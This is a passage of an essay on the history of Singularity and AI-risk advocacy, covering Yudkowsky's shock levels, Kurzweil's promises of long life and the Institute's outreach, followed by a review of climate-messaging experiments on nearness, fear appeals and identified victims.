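On the second day of the open discussion, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had spent a lot of time telling people to worry about reaching the Singularity "instead of detailing the Utopia that would come afterwards". In context, this is closer to a point in his favour than an admission that Watson had been right, though it sounds like one when quoted alone. He described giving up childhood dreams of exploring the galaxy and living in his favourite science fiction, and he distrusted any philosophy that promised him what he wanted. By that standard, an advocate who dwells on how wonderful people's lives will be is encouraging them to believe something because they would like it to be true.

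The standard is demanding, and it also applies to warnings. A reader who fears for a child may accept a bad argument as readily as one who hopes to live for ever. But whether something will happen to you is a separate question from whether you would enjoy it, and a writer can answer the first without flattering anybody.

In 1996 Yudkowsky was sure that the Powers would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", which they might do simply for efficiency. He wrote that he could let the probabilities vary between 0% and 90% and would still work for the Singularity, because humanity would die out one day and might at least give birth to something greater first.

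Very few parents would accept that reasoning on behalf of their children. It also shows how unreliable the personal part of the pamphlet would have been. In two years, his answer to "Will it affect me?" had gone from an upgrade to possible death, though the argument that machines would improve themselves had barely changed.

The pamphlet was supposed to reach a majority of the human race. In April 1999, a notice titled *LIST: Singularitarians* invited a far smaller group to a new email list restricted to dedicated people who had time, brains, influence or money.

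## From shock levels to promises of long life, 1999–2013

Members of the new Singularitarian list could discuss superhuman minds calmly, but the subject alarmed most of the people they hoped to reach. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote a short web page, *Future Shock*, that sorted people into "shock levels" by how strange a future technology they could discuss without alarm.

| Shock level | Example of what people at this level take calmly | Typical person |
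|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use | The average person |
| 1 | Virtual reality, or living to 100 | A programmer or a reader of Wired |
| 2 | Medicine that stops people dying of old age | A science fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, uploading, human-level AI | An Extropian |
| 4 | The Singularity | A Singularitarian |

Yudkowsky advised speakers to stay close to the listener's own level. He thought an idea one level up would produce enthusiasm, two levels up either wild enthusiasm or disbelief, and three levels up fear. An idea four levels up, he thought, might get the speaker burned at the stake. Someone still nervous about virtual reality could hear about medical immortality, but not yet about uploading.

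These rules hardly allow an advocate to mention the Singularity to an average person, who is four levels below it. The advocate would have to start with virtual reality and work up.

The scale ranks technologies by how strange they are, not by how much they matter to the listener. Travel between galaxies ranks far above software that takes over a bookkeeper's job, even though she could lose her house because of the software and the travel would affect nobody she knows. An advocate who considers only the shock level could keep her calm without ever giving her a reason to care.

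People soon used the scale for things it did not measure. Yudkowsky (2000), in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, observed that nearly everyone used it to describe what fascinated people, whereas he had meant what they could "take in stride". (He put New Age believers at about minus three, because pyramids still impressed them.)

Others treated the levels as beliefs. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a blog post, argued that it is suspicious for people's levels to mostly go up, since someone who knows which way her opinion will move ought to move it now. The post's explanation was that people picture only the most likely future. Suppose a novice gives molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion a 20% chance each, while a better-informed forecaster gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average, but the novice's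 most likely future contains none of the four and the forecaster's contains one, so the novice looks unimaginative.

Several readers replied that shock levels concern emotion. One wrote that if you stand at the edge of a cliff every day for a month, you can predict that you will be less afraid at the end. Another, a former Singularitarian, was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen. So an advocate who raises a listener's shock level may make the conversation calmer without changing what the listener believes.

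The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, nevertheless recommended the scale as "a key tool of memetic engineering" and suggested that careful wording could move people up it. Nobody tested this. The scale is also hard to prove wrong, because a two-level jump can produce delight or disbelief. Yudkowsky himself later warned in *Eutopia is Scary* that a prediction is not right just because it shocks people, though he argued that Benjamin Franklin would probably think life had improved since the eighteenth century and still find the present frightening.

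### A plan to avoid publicity

Yudkowsky (1999) applied the shock levels in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document that explained how to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before a war fought with nanotechnology could destroy humanity. He hoped that most people would not notice the plan, although the pamphlet three years earlier was supposed to reach most of the human race.

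He wrote that the easiest path needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in the project, politicians who left it alone and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He doubted these conditions would last, because somebody else would spread the idea if the Singularitarians did not. But if they could reach the Singularity without it becoming a public policy issue, he thought maybe they should.

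He therefore proposed approaching people in stages. The movement would first look for founders, funders, writers and brilliant programmers through outlets such as the technology site Slashdot and the science fiction magazine Analog. Later it would try to win over Silicon Valley. It would turn to the general public only when it had to, or when it had the resources to handle a controversy.

From his experience with a website, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one person who would help. An audience of science fiction fans or transhumanists might do ten times better. At those rates, finding 50 helpers would take 50,000 ordinary readers or 5,000 from the selected audience. These estimates explain why he could be relaxed about failing to persuade nearly everyone.

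The plan lists truck drivers who had lost their jobs among the groups whose reactions the movement had to worry about, along with Greenpeace, politicians and televangelists. Yudkowsky took unemployment seriously, and wanted to hold back uses of AI that would cause it suddenly and speed up others, such as software that taught children mathematics. But the plan was for people who already thought the Singularity desirable, not for workers worried about their jobs.

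For newcomers, Yudkowsky recommended a "first-step document", such as a magazine article, with links to stranger material for anyone who wanted it. He advised that it mention AI and nanotechnology but leave out godlike minds and the feedback loop in which AI improves itself, although that loop is central to Good's argument. A writer in a hurry could instead ask what happens when computers that double in speed every two years are doing the research. Even so, Yudkowsky thought the general public would eventually have to face a jump of three levels, because one could not say much about the Singularity below level 3.

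Yudkowsky's rule for honest omission, "invariance under the whole story", let a writer leave things out if someone who later read everything would not feel deceived. The writer could stay vague about what superhuman minds would do for people, but if he expected them to rebuild the solar system, he could not describe them as a friendly group of slightly cleverer humans. This rule is stricter than the pamphlet's talk of powers beyond imagination, but it still lets readers imagine something much milder than the writer expects. Yudkowsky was confident that a reader who found this out would blame her own imagination, though some readers would surely blame him.

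He also advised against "holding out a big carrot, like eternal life or infinite wealth", because people who thought the technology unnatural would think the reward unnatural too. In his view, they needed moral reasons, such as the chance to heal the world, and needed to feel strong enough to change it.

Yudkowsky added a note to the plan after he helped to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He wrote that much of the document was now obsolete because a private research team might be able to do the work without first creating a whole AI industry. Such a team would have even less need to reach a large audience.

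### "Your family's financial future"

Others were willing to offer personal incentives. In *Simplify! A modest proposal*, sent to the Extropians' list on 3 September 2000, Molloy (2000) shared the text of a website by John Smart, who had worked in private education and wanted to teach the general public about the Singularity. Smart began with exponential growth and the history of the universe. Later, under the heading "Understanding the Singularity is Profitable", he told readers that certain sectors would consistently outperform the rest of the market, and that with a sound, diversified strategy, this knowledge would "help secure your family's financial future".

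The appeal was personal, and readers could act on it the same day. They could also check it much sooner than Smart's other predictions, since he placed the Singularity 10 to 140 years away. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology companies, lost nearly three-quarters of its value over the next two years and did not recover until 2014. Smart recommended a long view, and a patient investor would eventually have done well, but a family that needed the money in 2002 would have had good reason to doubt the rest of the website.

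### Growth curves and long life

Kurzweil made the same combination famous. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), moves between the history of the universe and the reader's own body, with more pages on the universe.

Kurzweil argues that people underestimate how fast technology will advance because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He introduces his theory with the example of a lake where lily pads double every few days. When they cover less than 1% of the water, the lake's owner thinks it safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and the owner returns to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead.

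He then puts numbers on the future. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the twenty-first century will bring

20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years of progress

at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil rounds this to about 20,000 years, a thousand times the progress of the twentieth century. The sum is fine, but nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", and the total depends entirely on the doubling.

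Kurzweil supports the doubling with charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. He combined fifteen lists from different sources to show that he had not picked events to suit his argument. But all fifteen come from modern authors, who know recent history in much finer detail than ancient history, and combining their lists removes only their individual quirks, not any bias they share.

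Kurzweil scatters personal promises among the curves. He calls the human body "version 1.0" and describes it as frail and tiresome to maintain. After the Singularity, he writes, "We will be able to live as long as we want". He says tiny robots will reverse ageing, unless biotechnology has already done it.

Kurzweil also made a much more modest promise. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat all they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil told him it would take five to ten. Nobody could buy such a drug in 2015. The weight-loss drugs that became popular in the 2020s arrived decades earlier than Watson expected, but they work mostly by making people want to eat less.

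In 1996 Yudkowsky and Kennita Watson, a member of the Extropians' list, had both seen that an advocate could not describe life beyond a point where prediction fails. Kurzweil avoided this problem by defining the Singularity as a period of extremely rapid change. He found it hard to see past the Singularity but thought people could still say meaningful things about life after it, so he was free to make promises about that life.

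On page 30, a character in a dialogue, Molly, finally asks what all this means for her. She wants some warning so that she can polish her résumé, and George, a machine from 2048, offers to do it for her. When he says that machines will revere biological people, she replies that being a revered pet was not what she had in mind. Kurzweil, who also appears in the dialogue, compares preserving humans to preserving the rainforest, and Molly points out that rainforest preservation is going badly.

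Molly asks the kind of question that the 1996 pamphlet left out. Kurzweil gives her most of the good lines but does not fully answer her. George promises that she will have everything she needs, but she has only his word for it, and she has already worried that he will keep her happy and uninformed.

Kurzweil had also written *Fantastic Voyage* with a doctor, Terry Grossman, to help people stay healthy until medicine could extend their lives much further. A reader could change her diet that week, much as a farm family could start with an electric iron. But the family could see that the iron worked, while someone who takes vitamins to live until 2045 will not know for decades whether they helped.

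### Reach, and a nearer sequel

Kurzweil attracted wide attention. His publisher credits *The Singularity Is Near* and an earlier book with inspiring several major films, hundreds of books and thousands of articles. That claim may be exaggerated, but Time did put his forecast on its cover in February 2011, with a headline saying that man would become immortal in 2045. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of such ideas, described *The Singularity Is Near* as probably the standard introduction to the Singularity. It also called the book "rather long and repetitive" and directed readers to a six-page magazine article in which Kurzweil covered the same ground.

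Time's editors evidently thought that immortality would sell magazines, but none of this shows how many people he persuaded, or whether the growth curves or the promise of a long life persuaded them.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil conceded that for most readers in 2005 the subject had been "relatively far removed from daily reality". The Singularity was then forty years away. He still dated it to 2045, when babies born as he wrote would be leaving university, and said this made it near in a different way, "on a very personal level".

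In the 2005 chapter, work comes up mainly in Molly's joke about her résumé, while the sequel has one chapter on the future of jobs and another on health over the next thirty years. Kurzweil admits that many workers will suffer and that failure to manage the risks could threaten human survival. But the order of the argument has hardly changed. The introduction explains exponential growth and reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and chapter 1 goes back to the birth of the laws of physics.

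By 2024 Kurzweil could at least point to language models as an existing example, something advocates of space colonies and assemblers never had. He expected tens of millions of people to have used such models by the time his book reached readers.

### Essays, summits and a blog

The Singularity Institute put more of its effort into explanation. The two approaches overlapped at the annual Singularity Summits it ran from 2006, where Kurzweil was one of the speakers. But the institute itself wrote little about how long people might live.

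*What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog's copy of what appears to be the Institute's introduction to the subject, presents smarter minds as the important idea but calls this "the hardest part of the Singularity to discuss". Faster brains are easier to discuss. Signals in neurons travel at up to 150 metres a second, while light travels two million times faster. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a year in 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates to the present in under 22 hours.

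Speed is easy to calculate but says little about intelligence, since a chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would still be a chimpanzee. For smarter minds, the introduction relies on the difference between the species. It counts 3 billion letters in the human genome, about 1.6% of them different from a chimpanzee's. At two bits a letter, that is

3,000,000,000 × 0.016 × 2 ÷ 8 = 12 million bytes,

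so a fairly small change in "software" separates chimpanzees from people. This suggests that a large gain in intelligence need not require an enormous redesign. It does not explain what a mind smarter than ours would do, and the text says that nobody can know. By the end it has run out of metaphors. A reader who wondered about her own future would have learned only that it was unpredictable.

Yudkowsky knew that his writing was demanding. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, regretted writing it for people who already knew the issues. When he announced it, he warned that readers would probably also need to read his technical paper on AI, which was about as long as a short book, to be persuaded. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Explainers shoot high. Aim low!*, advised experts to aim several school grades below their intended audience. He had written an introduction to probability for schoolchildren,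 and undergraduates and professors found it useful.

The Institute's 2011 *Singularity FAQ* shows how hard that is. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it and asked for comments on LessWrong, a blog about clear reasoning that Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. One reader thought the FAQ was still "a few inferential leaps" ahead of many likely readers, who would not know that a computer might run a copy of a brain far faster than the brain itself. Muehlhauser answered that people know their calculators are faster than they are. The reader replied that going from calculators to neurons was a leap, and Muehlhauser added a few words about the speed of circuits.

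Another reader objected to the word "utilitarian" and to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machines", which the FAQ explained only through a link. A third noticed that it defined the Singularity as an intelligence explosion and then listed dates from people who meant something else. What Kurzweil predicted for 2045 had little in common with what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser fixed this too. The comments made the FAQ clearer and more accurate, but they came from people already interested enough to read drafts, who did not ask him to explain how an intelligence explosion would affect someone's job.

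LessWrong was an attempt to supply the missing steps in full. Yudkowsky had spent years posting essays, often daily, about probability, self-deception and how words mislead people. A visitor could read dozens of these essays before reaching one about the Singularity. He hoped that readers who learned to reason well would judge the argument about AI on its merits.

In 2010 Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel in which Harry grows up with a scientist and arrives at Hogwarts wanting to run experiments on magic. It is not about AI, and it makes no promises about the reader's future. In LessWrong's user surveys of 2011 and 2012, the novel was one of the most common ways people had found the site, along with links from other blogs. Kennita Watson had recommended fiction as an introduction to the Singularity. Yudkowsky's novel introduced readers to a way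 of thinking, and those who stayed on the site learned about the Singularity later.

The surveys reached only people who stayed and chose to answer, so they cannot show how many readers enjoyed the novel and went no further. Persuasion also had limits among those who stayed, since in both years more respondents picked an engineered pandemic than hostile AI as the most likely catastrophe.

### Why the public did not worry

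Yudkowsky had a psychological explanation for why most people took the end of humanity so calmly. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, a chapter in a 2008 book about catastrophes, he went through experiments on how people misjudge danger:

- Three groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people picture one oily bird and price the picture, a death toll in the billions will not move them much either.
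- When smoke came into a waiting room, 75% of people sitting alone reported it. Groups of three did so only 38% of the time. People may see that others are calm about a global risk and conclude that there is no emergency.
- People who live on flood plains often fail to buy flood insurance, even when the government subsidises it heavily, because they judge by the floods they remember. Nobody remembers an extinction.

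The homeowners in the flood example did not act even though their own houses were at risk, which suggests that personal stakes are not enough.

Yudkowsky also noticed that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer could discuss human extinction calmly, even though extinction would include their child's death. This is close to an argument for personal-stakes framing, because "humanity" is abstract but includes the listener's family. Yudkowsky used the point to diagnose an error in his readers' thinking, but he could equally have used it to decide how to open his own arguments.

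Robin Hanson drew on construal level theory in "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", a post from a 2008 debate that he and Yudkowsky later published as an e-book. He argued that when people think about the far future, they rely on trends and theories, neglect detail and practicality, and become too confident. In his account, they picture grand conflicts over symbolic values and overlook the possibility that the future will be full of odd individuals going about their daily lives.

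This might explain why the public treats the Singularity as a story about somebody else. But Hanson's warning fits the advocates at least as well, since they were making confident predictions from theory about a single event that would decide everything. He was debating one of them at the time. The experiments behind construal level theory have since replicated very poorly, so neither side should rely on it. Hanson's advice to distrust a tidy story about the distant future is sensible even without those experiments.

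### What the sceptics heard

People who explain disagreement this way assume the advocates were right and try to explain why others failed to see it. Yudkowsky was aware of this danger, and near the end of his chapter he told readers to refute an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing his psychology. He asked why the psychology would matter if there were no such errors.

One objection from sceptics was that growth which looks exponential usually levels off into an S-curve, as a population's does when it runs out of food. Smart replied on his website that information is "not matter dependent" and always comes to use less space and energy, but a computer still needs both. A better reply is that the curve may not level off until machines far exceed human ability, and nobody knew where the limit was.

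Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that faster chips do not produce better software by themselves. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards human-level AI, because the brain looked more complicated the more scientists learned about it. Kurzweil had predicted in 2005 that scientists would understand every region of the brain within two decades and use that knowledge to model human intelligence. He was wrong, but Allen and Greaves were also wrong to expect that limited knowledge of the brain would hold back AI. By 2024 language models designed without a detailed map of the brain were writing essays and passing bar exams.

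A reader in 2005 could therefore have had an excellent objection to how Kurzweil thought his predicted outcome would come about and still have been too sceptical about the outcome itself. That would be an ordinary forecasting error, and calling it a bias would not have helped her see which part of her reasoning to change.

Other critics doubted the motive. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious vision, calling it "the rapture for nerds", a phrase from the novelist Ken MacLeod. Kurzweil made the comparison easy by naming his sixth epoch "The Universe Wakes Up", writing of the universe's "destiny", and offering believers control over their own deaths. The personal promise probably did some harm here, because the more an advocate offers people what they have always wanted, the more he sounds like someone they already disbelieve.

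A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. But if advocates believed in the Singularity because they were afraid to die, they might be expected to predict it just in time to save themselves. (Kurzweil, who predicted it for 2045, will be 97 that year.) Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, researchers concerned about AI risk, tested this in 2012 on 95 predictions of human-level AI. They found no link between the predicted date and the forecaster's life expectancy, which counts against fear of death as an explanation. But more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, which gave sceptics a different reason to distrust the dates.

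Most of the public had never heard the argument, or had heard only that some people in California expected to live for ever, so neither bias nor objections explain why most of them did not accept it. The bias explanation and the sceptics' reply apply only to the few people who had paid attention, including Hal Finney, Hanson and many LessWrong users, who knew the argument well and still disagreed with parts of it.

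### A few researchers and donors

The Institute needed only perhaps a few dozen people who could do mathematics or pay for it, and theory-first writing has advantages for finding them. Anyone who will spend years looking for mistakes in an argument has to understand it, and a person who enjoys a long technical essay is more likely to be good at the work than one who wants to live to 150. Yudkowsky estimated one helper per 1,000 readers, so an essay could succeed even if 99.9% of its readers ignored it, whereas a candidate for office needs the support of a much larger share of the audience.

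Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is the best example. Mara Hvistendahl reported in 2019 that he came across Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 2007. It opens with a molecule copying itself billions of years ago, and Yudkowsky said he had put in as much future shock as he could. The essay breaks nearly every rule for addressing the public, but Tallinn read on, later met Yudkowsky to question him, and became one of the most important funders of research on AI risk.

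The arguments succeeded more slowly with Holden Karnofsky. In 2012, while advising donors on where to give, he posted a long critique of the Institute to LessWrong and recommended against funding it. He thought that its forecast depended on many assumptions all holding at once, and that people might build AI as a tool that answers questions instead of an agent that pursues goals. The numbered premises and long essays gave him specific claims to dispute, and the argument continued. By 2016 he had changed his mind about several of these questions, and Open Philanthropy was treating advanced AI as a priority.

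Two famous cases are not enough to show that theory persuades donors better than personal appeals do. Nobody tested a personal appeal on Tallinn, such as an essay about his children, and Kurzweil's promises may have brought in supporters too. The approach also caused problems beyond the Institute's own website. It attracted people much like those already there, who were poorly placed to notice what would put off everybody else. Journalists who wanted to explain the subject to the public found Kurzweil's promises of immortality and essays meant for programmers.

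At the end of 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it spent that year moving its effort from outreach to mathematics.

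## Climate campaigns as a test of nearness, fear and stories, 2006–2026

Unlike the Singularity Institute, climate campaigners had to keep appealing to the general public, because they wanted carbon taxes and new power stations, which need majority support in many countries. Psychologists have followed their efforts closely and have tested more messages on ordinary people about climate change than about any other abstract, long-term danger.

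Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) was mostly a lecture with graphs of temperature and carbon dioxide. Gore added personal stories, including his sister's death from lung cancer, but they were about his life and not the viewer's. In a paper published the same year, the psychologist Elke Weber argued that global warming did not scare people yet because fear comes largely from experience, and most people knew about climate change only from descriptions and statistics. The obvious remedy was to describe climate change as something happening here and now, to people like the listener.

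### Near and distant at once

That remedy assumed the public thought of climate change as remote. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) tested this in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, using interviews with 1,822 people across Britain at the start of 2010. The questions covered the kinds of distance in construal level theory. Of those interviewed, 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects of climate change. A majority (53%) thought their own area was likely to be affected, and 30% disagreed. Although 45% expected a big impact on people like themselves, 46% thought developing countries would bear most of the harm. Doubt was more common than a sense of distance, with 70% saying the effects were uncertain and 40% saying people exaggerated how serious the problem was.

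People who saw climate change as nearer and more certain were also more worried about it. Answers about distance and doubt together accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern. Spence and colleagues pointed out that people who expect enormous effects will naturally expect them to reach their own town. A belief about the size of the effects could therefore produce both the worry and the sense of nearness, and a single survey cannot distinguish this from nearness causing the worry.

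However, people who thought developing countries would suffer most were more prepared than others to cut their own energy use, although they were no more worried. The researchers therefore recommended telling people about both local and distant harm. The University of Nottingham's press release, *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, mentioned both, but its headline mentioned only local harm.

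In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed opinion polls and studies of behaviour and concluded that most people already saw climate change as happening now and close by. Those who saw it as distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it feel nearer did not reliably get people to do more.

Campaigners had explained the public's inaction by saying that people saw climate change as remote, without first checking whether they did. Americans greatly underestimate how many of their fellow citizens support climate policies, and van Valkengoed told Grist that this myth could be one reason. It may have done some harm, since people who believe that nobody else cares have less reason to join a campaign.

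### Local versions of a global danger

Local messages have sometimes worked. Leila Scannell and Robert Gifford reported in 2013 that British Columbia residents who read about the effects of climate change in their own region were more engaged with the issue than residents who read nothing.

Matto Mildenberger, Mark Lubell and Michelle Hummel tested a more personal version by giving residents of the San Francisco Bay Area information about how rising seas would affect the places where they lived. They reported in a 2019 paper that this sometimes reduced concern about sea-level rise among people who believed the climate was changing. It also did not make people willing to pay more for the region's defences. The likely reason is that most homes in the area will stay dry, which their owners can see from an accurate map.

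An honest message about how a problem will affect its audience may reassure them. This is especially likely with climate change because the worst effects often fall elsewhere. British and American respondents have tended to judge the effects more serious in distant places, and they are probably right. A British campaigner who uses a flood in Birmingham as an example instead of one in Bangladesh is describing a danger that is closer to the audience but also smaller.

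Two reviews in 2015 warned against assuming that making climate change feel closer always persuades people. Adrian Brügger and colleagues found mixed results and argued that a threat that feels close can make people defensive. Rachel McDonald, Hui Yi Chai and Ben Newell argued that the best distance depends on the audience's values and on how much emotion the message evokes.

*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (2016) suggests how nearness could matter without winning people over. When judging the risks and deciding which actions to support, participants who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism, while those who focused on near effects relied more on fear. This somewhat resembles the 1981 exam experiment, where personal relevance changed what students based their opinions on but did not make them more favourable overall. The evidence about fear is limited, because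 the expected pattern appeared with the fear participants reported but not with the fear researchers tried to create. It may therefore reflect some other difference between anxious and calm people.

### Eleven treatments in 63 countries

The experiments on local messages used different audiences and different measures of success, which makes them hard to compare. Vlasceanu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 11 treatments in a single experiment. Their collaborators proposed 36, and the team merged the duplicates and dropped those that would not work internationally. From July 2022 to July 2023, participants in 63 countries each received one treatment at random or, in the control group, read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered the same questions.

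The final task was deliberately dull. Participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree for every page completed, up to eight trees per participant.

| Outcome | What participants did | Best treatment | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rated four statements, such as that climate change is a global emergency | Making climate change feel near | 2.3% (1.6 to 2.9) |
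| Policy support | Rated nine policies, including carbon taxes | Writing a letter to a child | 2.6% (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Sharing | Said whether they would post a tip about eating less meat and dairy | A "doom and gloom" message | 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6) |
| Effort | Searched numbers to plant trees | None | None |

By the researchers' estimate, each range in brackets has a 94% chance of containing the true effect.

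The treatment that made climate change seem near had the largest effect of any treatment on belief, but not on the other outcomes. People read about two recent disasters in their own region, which for Americans included the hurricanes that hit Texas and Florida in 2017. They ticked the parts of their lives they thought climate change affected, such as health and food, and then learned that the correct answer was all of them. Finally, they wrote about how climate change would affect their family, friends and community.

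The small gain may not come from nearness. The treatment began by telling people that humans were without doubt the main cause of climate change, and one of the four belief statements was that human activities cause it, so some participants may have remembered what they had just read.

For the letter, participants thought of a child under five and imagined that child reading it in about 2055, as an adult with a family. They wrote about what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave behind a healthy planet. This treatment increased policy support the most, even though it concerned a date more than 30 years away. Advocates can apparently make a distant event personal without pretending that it is close, if it involves someone the listener cares about.

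The letter also required participants to describe themselves as trying to protect the planet. Having just written that, they may have felt awkward about opposing a carbon tax a minute later. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted, or whether hearing a speech about a child would have the same effect as spending several minutes writing to one.

The gloomy message told readers that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was missing much worse dangers. It did best on the outcome that cost participants least, a willingness to post something on social media. (The third of participants who did not use social media were left out of that comparison.)

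All three winning treatments appeared to reduce tree planting. They were among the longest, so some people may have lost patience before they reached the numbers. When the researchers adjusted for length, some of the reductions remained, and five other treatments showed small benefits. Half of the participants finished all eight pages anyway, which limited how much any treatment could help.

The treatments also had different effects on sceptics. Making climate change feel near raised belief even among people whose initial belief was below 35 out of 100, but did little to raise their support for policy. The gloomy message lowered policy support among people whose initial belief was between 0 and 65, while the letter raised it across nearly the whole range. The average participant started at about 86, however, so most of the audience already agreed. A campaigner who looked only at the gloomy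 message's average effect on sharing could miss that it reduced policy support among the people she most needed to persuade.

People would not have guessed these patterns in advance. In a linked study, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as "nothing will work".

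### Fear, and something to do about it

The gloomy message described a threat but offered no remedy. Health campaigners have long argued over whether such messages work or whether frightened people just look away. Many believe that a threat helps only when the message also offers a remedy. Psychologists use the term "efficacy" for people's belief that they can do what the message recommends and that doing it will help.

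*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations further in the intended direction than messages with less fear or none. At that size, someone who saw the frightening message would have about a 58% chance of scoring higher than someone who had not.

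Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43. Messages with only a threat still worked, but their average effect was about half as large, at 0.21. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not increase its effect, although only 21 samples tested this.

The researchers also separated how bad a danger is from whether it could happen to the reader. The change in wording can be small. In one of the original experiments, on breast cancer, both versions said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, and the more personal version added, "You also run that risk!"

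| What the message stressed | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Personal risk only | 0.43 | 20 |
| Severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 17 |

Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, while messages that also stressed personal risk changed all three. This is some of the best evidence that people respond when they learn that a danger could reach them personally. It is weaker than the table suggests, though, because the ranges around 0.39 and 0.23 overlap and the experiments in each row differed in other ways too.

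Most of this research on fear appeals concerned health. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24. About four-fifths of all the samples measured the response within a day. Fear appeals did better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a habit.

The difference between a vaccination and a climate policy is larger than any of these. Someone who gets vaccinated protects herself, but turning down the heating won't keep her own house from flooding unless millions of other people and several governments act as well. Viewers of *The Day After* likewise couldn't protect themselves from nuclear war by acting alone.

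Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, a finding that the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) highlighted. The gloomy climate message, however, reduced support for policy among doubters. Both findings can be right, because the review did not compare people who accepted the danger with people who doubted it, and doubters may see a frightening message as an attempt to manipulate them. Most of the health messages also concerned dangers that nobody disputed, such as lung cancer.

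Two large American tests from 2025 suggest that the kind of efficacy matters. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared 17 treatments on 7,624 people. Having people imagine the future motivated action most. Explaining how much difference various actions would make changed people's estimates but had little effect on what they did. Feedback on people's carbon footprints, a tool first promoted by the oil company BP, also failed to motivate them.

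A footprint calculator is about as personal as a climate message can be, but it estimates the emissions a person has caused, when she may have wanted to know what she stands to lose. The failure of the calculators is therefore evidence about personal blame, and little evidence about whether appeals to personal stakes work.

In the other test, Danielle Goldwert, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 17 ways of getting people to speak up, contact politicians or give money, using a sample of more than 31,000 Americans. The most consistently effective treatment gave examples of what people can achieve by acting together and emphasized that taking part feels good. It raised advocacy by up to ten percentage points. People may rightly doubt that their own diet will alter the climate and still believe that a large movement can change a law. If so, warnings about a collective danger need to include something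 people can do about it together.

### One victim or many

Campaigners who find statistics too cold often look for a single person to represent the people behind the numbers. The experiment they cite most is in Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). People who had just earned a few dollars for filling in a survey could give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph, while others read figures on how many millions of Africans needed food. Those who read about Rokia gave considerably more. Adding the figures to her story lowered donations.

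Small and colleagues also told some participants in advance that people give more to one identified person, such as Rokia, than to millions in need, to see if they would correct for it. Those participants gave less to Rokia and no more to the millions.

This finding has not held up well, though it seems to be ideal evidence against theory-first arguments. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment and found that reading about one identified child made no difference to how much people gave. They estimated that identification explained at most 0.3% of the variation in giving. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt to repeat the study and marks that attempt as failed.

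Other research has also found little evidence that people help more when a victim is identified. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, summarised in a published peer review by Gilad Feldman, pooled 41 effects and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The largest study, with 12,802 people, found a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the overall correlation fell to 0.002, and the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no advantage for one victim over many in two studies of about 1,000 people each.

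Identified victims may affect feelings more than they affect giving. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that stories about them raised sympathy, as expected, but did not reliably raise donations. Donations did rise when people were first asked how much they would give to help one child, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. This "unit asking" worked whether or not the children were identified.

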